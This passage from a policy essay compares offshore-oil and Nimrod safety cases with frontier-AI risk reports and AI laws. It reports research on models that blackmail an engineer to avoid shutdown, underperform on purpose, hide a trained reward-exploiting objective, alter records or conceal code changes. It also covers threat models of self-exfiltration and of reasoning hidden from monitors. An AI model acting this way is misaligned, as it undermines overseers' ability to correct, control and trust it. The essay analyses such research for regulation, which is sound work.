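The trend also stops being statistically significant once the analysis includes the price of oil. Acheampong and colleagues included the price because it affects how much companies produce and how much they spend on safety. The second of their two statistical models is better suited to leaks that are unevenly spread across installations.

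| Statistical model | Yearly change in leaks | Yearly change after including the oil price |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | −3.2% | −0.8%, not significant |
| Negative binomial | −3.6% | −5.1%, not significant |

The price of oil rose a lot between 1995 and 2011, so the models can't easily separate its effect from that of time. One model gives an even faster fall when it includes the price, so the results don't show that the regulations failed. But the uncertainty is wide enough that there may have been no separate trend.

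The timing also weakens the case that safety cases caused the improvement. When Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year separately, no year before 2008 differed significantly from 1995, although every installation had needed an accepted safety case since the end of 1995. Their estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, which doesn't fit the falling counts, so the yearly figures may not be reliable. If the improvement did come late, HSE's inspections could be part of the reason.

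HSE became worried about the condition of equipment while inspecting installations between 2000 and 2004, so it examined maintenance on about 100 of them and published the results in 2007. Paterson calls the findings troubling. Maintenance quality varied widely, even between installations run by the same company, and some companies struggled to keep track of which equipment was faulty or overdue for maintenance. HSE thought that engineers had lost influence within the companies and that senior managers didn't understand the danger of running with degraded safety equipment. HSE had accepted safety cases from all these companies, which were meant to keep them up to date, but even a safety case that was accurate when written is no use if the equipment it describes has since deteriorated.

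The warnings continued in 2018, when HSE told the industry that several recent leaks had come "perilously close to disaster". According to JPT's *Offshore Industry Has Come 'Perilously Close to Disaster'*, the number of leaks fell from 186 in 2010 to 81 in 2014, then rose to 101 in 2016. HSE wrote to all production operators in the North Sea to ask what they were doing to improve.

The absence of disasters in the North Sea since the safety case regime began is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the regime works. Its defenders cite this record, and Zotov (2021) writes in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that major accidents used to recur there and stopped once the regime began. However, disasters were also rare before the regime, and Piper Alpha was the only one of its size in the first 24 years of drilling in British waters. If the risk had never changed, there would have been about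 a 1 in 3 chance of getting through the next 25 years without another. Counting the Sea Gem as a second disaster lowers that chance to about 1 in 8.

An official review of the latest version of the regulations, *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), concluded that the regime was still "fit for purpose". Its main evidence was a set of small surveys, in which 20 of 21 respondents from industry, 12 of 14 workers' safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards. The companies had already paid for their safety cases, and the inspectors assessed safety cases as part of their job. The safety representatives had less reason to defend the system, so their support is more persuasive. But the surveys did not measure whether the risk of a major accident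 had fallen. One respondent from industry objected that the whole management system controls hazards, not "one safety case that few people read".

### How the Nimrod safety case missed the fire

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft from the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees. The fire broke out in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire extinguisher.

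The aircraft's safety case had been finished only the year before by the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the crash, called it a "lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said it had left 40% of the risks open or without proper controls, including the fatal one. The safety case also failed to address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and very hot pipes were close together. The review's executive summary concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

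According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That assumption was wrong. By the 3/*n* rule for clean tests, 30 years without a fatal fire shows only that the fleet's chance of having one is probably below 1 in 10 a year. Even that estimate assumes constant conditions, but the aircraft were old, the air force was flying them much harder, and the ministry kept postponing their retirement.

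The air and ground crews at the Nimrod's base, who knew the aircraft best, didn't help to write its safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. They could have described how the aircraft had aged and where it leaked. The ministry signed off the finished safety case during a slide presentation.

Haddon-Cave blamed decades of poor design changes, budget cuts and reorganisation as well as the safety case. He also found that military safety cases well beyond the Nimrod's were too long, and that outside consultants often wrote them without having seen the aircraft. The documents gave as much space to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones, and described an aircraft as designed rather than as it was after decades of use. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the procedure, but not whether the argument was sound. Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases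 during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, when a senior inspector said that using consultants to write them was "completely ineffective".

The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but no independent regulator had to accept it. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, helped write the safety case and decided whether it was good enough. An offshore operator that left 40% of its risks open would have had to explain itself to HSE. The ministry later accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave (2009) particularly welcomed its decision to create an independent airworthiness authority in a statement that December.

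### Leveson's criticism and the replies

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who helped develop STPA, warns that having to argue that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers writing a safety case will look for reasons to think the system is safe and may not try very hard to find out how it could kill someone. A regulator who reads their argument may start to think the same way. The Nimrod team fits this description well, since it treated 30 years of flying as evidence of safety and didn't follow up the open hazards.

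Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's objections closely match Haddon-Cave's. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common criticisms of safety cases, including the claim that companies write them only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

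Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore regime as an HSE regulator in the 1990s, disputes Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he objects that the claim has no source and that North Sea data don't support it. He also thinks Leveson's paper relies too heavily on the Nimrod, which had a badly flawed version of the safety case system. He thinks a skilled regulator should counter confirmation bias by rigorously challenging the safety case, and that Leveson pays too little attention to this role.

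Wilkinson and Leveson also disagree about whether prescriptive rules would work better than safety cases. Leveson compares safety cases with the US Navy's programme for nuclear submarines. Wilkinson replies that prescriptive rules suit a single organisation with a few similar classes of submarine, but that offshore installations vary widely and are run by many companies. Frontier AI is probably closer to the offshore industry, because several companies build the models and each new model can behave differently from the last.

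Safety researcher Peter Ladkin (2014) raised another objection in a mailing-list discussion, asking why confirmation bias, if it is such a problem, doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator. Many of those engineers work for the manufacturer. The objection was fair at the time, but the 737 MAX crashes have since weakened it. Congressional investigators found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator had failed to pass on safety concerns.

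Leveson's criticism is a convincing warning about how people write safety cases, but not a good reason to prefer numerical targets. An engineer who wants a risk estimate to be below a limit can choose assumptions with just as much bias, as Zheng and colleagues feared would happen in Japan. A reviewer can at least challenge the reasoning in a written argument.

Neither side has much evidence about results. Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that there are few rigorous studies, and points out that it is hard to show that a safety case prevented an accident. His best evidence is a review of earlier research, which found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way.

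### Arguing for danger and writing less

One remedy is to change what the writers have to show. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He agreed with the safety researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly that the writers should argue that the risks are under control and identify where more work is needed. A Nimrod risk case would have had to open with the 40% of risks that nobody had dealt with properly.

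Renaming the document won't achieve much if the same people write it with the same hopes for it. The opposing risk case that Clymer and colleagues propose is a stronger remedy, because its independent authors would have a reason to look for problems. It costs more, and the authors would need access to the system and the company's data. For an AI model, they would probably also have to run their own tests.

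Haddon-Cave also wanted shorter documents, written by the organisation that operates the aircraft, with front-line crews playing a major part. Offshore oil safety cases have instead grown longer, and *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) describes some of 800 to 1,000 pages. The number of regulations rose from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, and some safety cases have to cover matters such as showers and washbasins, which have little to do with explosions. Thompson and Taylor, who are consultants in Aberdeen, blame the regulator for part of the added length, because each of its specialists wants enough detail to check one subject. They suggest a full version for the regulator and a "light" version that workers can use.

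A writer can shorten a safety case by leaving out its weakest assumptions. To address this, Haddon-Cave proposed a concise case backed by a single register of all the risks, which would let readers see the main argument quickly and still check the details. But this works only if the people who compile the register record the risks honestly, and often only front-line staff can tell whether they have.

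### The regulator and the workforce

Safety cases depend heavily on the regulator's skill. HSE asked about engineering, hazard analysis and management in the first offshore safety cases, and found basic flaws in some operators' risk calculations. A generalist would have missed many of these flaws. The work was so demanding that it became the top priority of HSE's offshore division. Wilkinson thinks the British and Australian regulators have had higher status and better pay than their American counterparts, at least in the past. A regulator of frontier AI would have to hire from the same small group of specialists as the companies, which can usually pay much more.

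The regulator also has to be able to refuse safety cases and to check that companies follow the ones it accepts. Under the 1992 regulations, operators had to resubmit their safety cases every three years. HSE found that each resubmission achieved less than the one before, and in 2005 it replaced the resubmissions with a thorough review every five years. HSE discovered the decay in offshore equipment through inspections. An AI regulator would similarly need to test the models and safeguards that companies are using, especially because a company can change a model in days, while changing an oil platform usually takes much longer.

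Workers need to know what the safety case says and be able to object to it. When HSE's researchers surveyed 1,102 offshore workers for the 1995 evaluation, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. But more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, and 19% of safety representatives didn't know that managers had a legal duty to consult them. Since 2005, each safety case has had to summarise how the operator consulted its workers.

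Consulting workers is less useful if they fear for their jobs. Burger found that the industry generally supported a legal requirement for confidential reporting of safety concerns. The same protection would matter in an AI company, where the engineers who train and test a model may be the first to notice that its safety case is wrong. They would need to be able to read the safety case and to contact the regulator without their employer's permission.

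## Can developers show that they understand their models?

An oil company can base its safety case on drawings of its platform. An AI developer has no equivalent, because training, rather than a designer, sets the billions of numbers that make up a model. Developers may therefore find it as hard to demonstrate understanding as to give a probability of failure.

### Knowing the hazard and knowing the model

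A developer can understand how its model could lead to harm in the world, including who might misuse it, what else those people would need, and which safeguards would stop them. It can also understand why the model behaves as it does, and so what it is likely to do in situations nobody has tested. The earlier safety case about biological misuse needs knowledge of the world to support its claim that specialists had found the main ways an attacker could use the model, and knowledge of the model to support its claim that extra training would have brought out any hidden ability.

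Developers can learn about the world with methods that other industries already use, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and interviews with specialists. They may miss things, but outsiders can look for omissions without seeing inside the model. For example, *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, called it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threats.

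Knowledge of the models themselves is much further behind. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally" in an introduction to its research that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

This ignorance matters little while a model is too weak to help an attacker, but it matters much more for the capable models Hubinger had in mind when proposing to test developers' understanding. Developers will therefore increasingly need knowledge that they mostly lack.

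### Searching for a planted objective

One way to test whether people can understand a model is to hide something in it and ask them to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), an experiment run largely at Anthropic. During training, developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a model's answers. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when that made the answer worse for the user.

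The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases and trained it not to reveal its aim. The model also exploited the remaining biases, although they had not rewarded it for those. This suggests that it had acquired a general objective and not just a list of habits.

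Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read the answers, as a customer can, and did not find the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to expose the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often recognise.

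The result is encouraging and suggests that access matters a great deal. But three successes in three attempts are consistent with a success rate as low as 37% (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), even if we treat the teams as independent trials. The game was also easier than a real audit, because the researchers had planted a single objective and left documents about it in the training data. An accidental objective would leave no such documents, and a developer examining a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

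Investigators did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another team couldn't reliably tell them from honest models. Questioning the models wasn't enough to identify them, because a strong model can imitate a weaker one convincingly. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Such training is therefore more useful for measuring what a model can do than for determining whether it is deceiving its developer.

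### Good scores and good behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. The table gives approximate results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

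| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with examples of good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with examples that also explain the reasons | 3% |
| A larger set of those explained examples | 1% |
| Examples of advising users about the users' own dilemmas | 1% |

Two different kinds of training therefore produced almost the same score. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on advice gave better audit results, with about one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of dilemmas. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved far more often than some later models in unfamiliar situations.

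Test scores alone would give a regulator no reason to prefer one kind of training to the other. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The developer knows what data it used, so the regulator can ask. The regulator could also keep some audits secret, as with the fixed set of dangerous requests for testing a filter.

The research also helped explain the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: Anthropic might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was mostly responsible. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that AI agents use. In the fictional dilemmas, the model seemed to fall back on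 what it had learned from stories about AI.

Several experiments support this explanation. The model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and less after training on stories about AIs that behave well. It also misbehaved less when researchers added tools to its safety training, even though the requests didn't call for them. An explanation like this would come close to passing Hubinger's more modest test, which requires developers to explain each failure after it happens. But Anthropic took about a year to reach it, and Kutasov and colleagues describe several of their results as surprising, which would presumably have happened less often if they had fully understood the model.

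Fixing one problem also doesn't show that a developer can predict the next. Anthropic has since described other failures in simulated workplaces, where AI agents altered records, hid a change to a program's code and mislabelled a transcript. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values. The difference came from an earlier stage of training, which used documents about the models' intended values. A developer that explained only its alignment training would therefore leave out part of why its model behaves as it does.

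More generally, Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on examples of good behaviour is often insufficient, and that good behaviour learned from cases that resemble the test might not carry over to very different situations. Anthropic has an interest in believing that its training works, so this admission deserves some weight. It undermines any safety case that assumes a model tested in one setting will behave equally well in another.

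Some researchers have lowered their ambitions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, explains why his team now prefers problems that let it test its methods on today's models. This is probably a good way to make progress, but regulators shouldn't count on having a complete explanation of a frontier model soon.

### Anthropic's risk reports under review

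Anthropic has published several arguments that the risk from its models is low. They are among the closest things to a safety case for a frontier model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them.

| Anthropic's argument | What the reviewers could see | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | The full report, internal documents and staff | Risk very low, evidence mostly adequate |
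| Automated research, February 2026 | The report and some private material | Risk very low, evidence inadequate |
| Automated research, August 2026 | A private version and extensive internal data | Risk low, but a warning threshold may have been crossed |

The October 2025 argument, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. The report considered whether a model acting on its own could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this might happen, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code, copying itself out of the company or sabotaging decisions in government. It relied on three general claims: that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

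METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each problem it found in Anthropic's report as minor, significant or critical, where a critical problem would probably change the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The final version listed 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical problems, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. In one criticism, METR objected that Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick the model as evidence that it was bad at complex tasks, when the two have little to do with each other.

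The reviewers' main disagreement was harder to resolve. They thought the model could be reasoning towards bad actions "instinctually", without writing down anything suspicious, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal it. They still considered this unlikely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, but both reasons will get weaker as models improve.

METR (2026) was much more critical of the February argument, in which Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research to be very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The reviewers objected to the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They also found that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. They would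 probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including their own tests of the model.

### The August 2026 report

By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report. Anthropic also disclosed that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

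The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) looks much like a safety case, with a series of numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and alignment tests. Each of these alone supports at most "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

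Several weak grounds for thinking a model safe can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, and each ground is four times as likely to look reassuring if the model is safe as if it isn't. If four independent grounds all look reassuring, the odds of safety rise to 4⁴, or 256 to 1. If all four share a weakness, the odds might be little better than 4 to 1. Researchers reported in METR's *Notes* that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from tests of ability, which could be such a weakness. Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among its limitations, but a reader still has to judge how many of the four grounds it weakens.

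Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. An AI model may well spot errors in a long document, but its approval can't add much confidence when the question is whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Readers of such a review have to trust that the company would also have allowed a harsher one to be published.

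### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up research, a company could develop dangerous models sooner than anyone expects and have less time to examine each one. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for this acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

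METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure how much AI R&D there had accelerated. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that METR's staff would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

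The team's main calculation, based on a score that combines many benchmarks, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It was much less sure of its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October.

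In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed with the August report that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

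The August report had also understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how its public and private versions differed. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The reviewers calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

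The public still can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse. But because of the redactions, METR could only list the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic improvements, and ask readers to trust its judgement.

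Earlier assessments were easier to check. The reviewers thought that Anthropic's redactions to its 2025 sabotage report were small and justified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted. The November assessment, however, dealt with some of the most commercially valuable information an AI company has. Regulators will probably face this conflict often, because competitors would want the same details that explain why a model is improving.

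Outsiders would have struggled to reach the same answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Data on unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. As in the experiment with the planted objective, people with inside access could learn things that a customer could not.

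### Specific gaps and wide ranges

A regulator that required a complete explanation of every frontier model would have to refuse them all. If it accepted partial explanations, it would have to decide how much understanding is enough, with no unit to measure it in. Sceptics can fairly conclude that developers can no more meet a standard of understanding than give a credible probability of catastrophe. This objection is strong against requiring a full account of why a model behaves as it does, but weaker against requiring a safety case, which only has to support particular claims. Some of those claims require little knowledge of the model's inner workings.

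Supporters of demonstrated understanding can also reply that their standard is useful even when a company fails to meet it. The reviewers of the February argument could say exactly what was wrong with it, so a regulator could have told Anthropic to survey more people, correct the count and address research that AI speeds up without fully automating. Suppose Anthropic had instead estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A regulator would see that the range was too wide, but wouldn't know from the range alone what to ask for. It would have to examine the assumptions behind the estimate, which also means reviewing an argument.

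However, anyone can see the uncertainty in a range that wide, while a well-written argument can make a weak conclusion sound secure. A reader who saw an estimate of 1.1 to 2.9 would know at once that the speed-up might exceed two, but would not learn this from "not yet by a factor of 2". The gap in Anthropic's filters lasted eleven months before the company disclosed it, and the Nimrod's safety case looked finished while 40% of its risks were still open. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes objections in several places in the August report without changing its conclusions. Longer, careful discussion could make that kind of mistake harder to see.

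Error bars can also hide gaps, because even a wide range is a useful warning only if the analyst has included the largest sources of doubt. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic's speed-up reflected only the uncertainty in each model's score. It left out the choice of which models to include and how to analyse them, and different choices could lower the estimate to 1.1. Someone who saw only the interval would have been too confident that the speed-up was at least 1.5.

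The reply about visible gaps is convincing if a skilled reviewer can see the evidence and somebody can act on the criticism. METR found the miscounted survey answer and the difference between the two versions of the August report, but it could not reject either argument. It also accepted the February conclusion despite finding the evidence inadequate. That was an honest judgement about the risk, but a regulator that approved a model despite inadequate evidence would give the company little reason to write a better argument next time.

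Bot Mutiny adds that, by METR's own account, criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A regulator with a legal right to the private version wouldn't face that risk. It could have questioned Anthropic's wording in August, almost three months before the public learned how close the company's own estimate had been to two.

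## What current AI laws and company policies require

METR could criticise Anthropic's risk reports but had no power to reject them. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand documents from an AI company, fine it, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. American states mostly require companies to publish a safety policy and follow it, and the federal government relies on voluntary promises. None of the rules in this table sets a maximum probability of harm.

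| Rule | What a company has to show | Key wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Its reasons for judging a model's risks acceptable | "a detailed justification" | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California's SB 53 | That it has published a safety policy and follows it | "write, implement, comply with" | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit in Illinois | Modelled on California's | From January 2027 |
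| White House Joint Commitment | That it has internal controls and an outside auditor | "robust internal controls" | Voluntary |

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Companies have extra duties if their general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk", and the usual test is whether training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. They can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance with the Act another way.

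Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, a company that signs must list the risks its model could pose, including cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must then write scenarios for how each could happen, model each risk with "state-of-the-art" methods, and estimate "the probability and severity of harm".

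The Code requires companies to estimate a probability, but not to express it as a number. Estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and one of the Code's examples is "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". One company might use "unlikely" for a chance of 1 in 10 and another for 1 in 10,000, so a regulator couldn't compare either company's estimate with a limit such as 1 in 100,000 a year.

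The company also decides how much risk is acceptable. For each risk, it has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Adding risk estimates to these tiers is optional. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability or attackers get around its safeguards. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it can't go ahead until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

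CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies have to set these criteria in advance, so they can't simply loosen them when a release is due. But a company can revise its policy at any time, as long as it records the changes and the reasons for them and sends the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This requirement should discourage a company from loosening its criteria the week before a launch, but it won't stop the company from loosening them gradually.

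Before release, the company must write a report for the AI Office that justifies its judgement and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case that lists its own defeaters, so the Code is closer to demonstrated understanding than to a numerical target. But unlike an offshore oil operator, an AI company doesn't need the regulator's approval to go ahead, so the Commission would have to intervene afterwards.

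The Code also has a moving baseline of the kind that Raman and colleagues warned about. It doesn't require a company to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is sensible for a single model, since a thief would gain little, but as downloadable models improve, companies can leave increasingly dangerous models unprotected.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies may not yet know which incidents they have to report. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the duty depends on a single unclear definition. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the AI Office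 about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

Four months is too short to show whether the Commission will challenge a company's reasons for calling a risk acceptable. Challenging those reasons will take expert staff. The specialists who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ mark within a few years. Unless the Commission raises that mark, staff would then have much less time for each model.

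### California's law and its imitators

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists ten subjects the policy must cover, including the company's thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its safeguards, and its use of outside assessors. A company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally (California Legislature, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*).

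The law requires a company to describe its thresholds but doesn't specify what they should measure or how strict they should be. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking its own policy, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises that its filter will miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and the filter misses 2 in 1,000. Another company promises an "appropriate" filter, which misses 20 in 1,000. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the second company's filter misses ten times as many dangerous requests. The US nuclear regulator avoided a similar problem by promising not to turn the industry's stricter safety goal into a requirement.

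Under SB 53, a company can also change its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could put adequate safeguards in place first. Publication lets outsiders notice and criticise such a change, but the law gives the state no power to enforce the old promise.

Supporters see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait. Under the law, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also considers mandatory transparency the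 right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

California's SB 53 is weaker on checking whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to find out, and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues support the law but agree that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. They add that the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the published policies should be. That decision matters because nobody can check whether a company is following a policy that makes no specific commitments.

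New York and Illinois have adopted California's basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have gone further and set a safety standard for the model itself, by banning companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Legislators amended the act to follow California's approach.

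Illinois added a new requirement that developers pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. A company's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and the maximum triples for any further violation (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

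These audits should catch a company that ignores its own policy, but they could miss flaws in the policy itself, just as the Nimrod's auditors missed a bad argument. An auditor in Illinois could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised, even if the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice, since companies can hardly run a separate safety programme for each state. It also warns that the federal government may try to override some of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and other countries broadly agree on the outline of such rules but still disagree about definitions and which companies the rules should cover.

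### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The numbers in the American laws describe how bad an accident would be, not how likely it is. California law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

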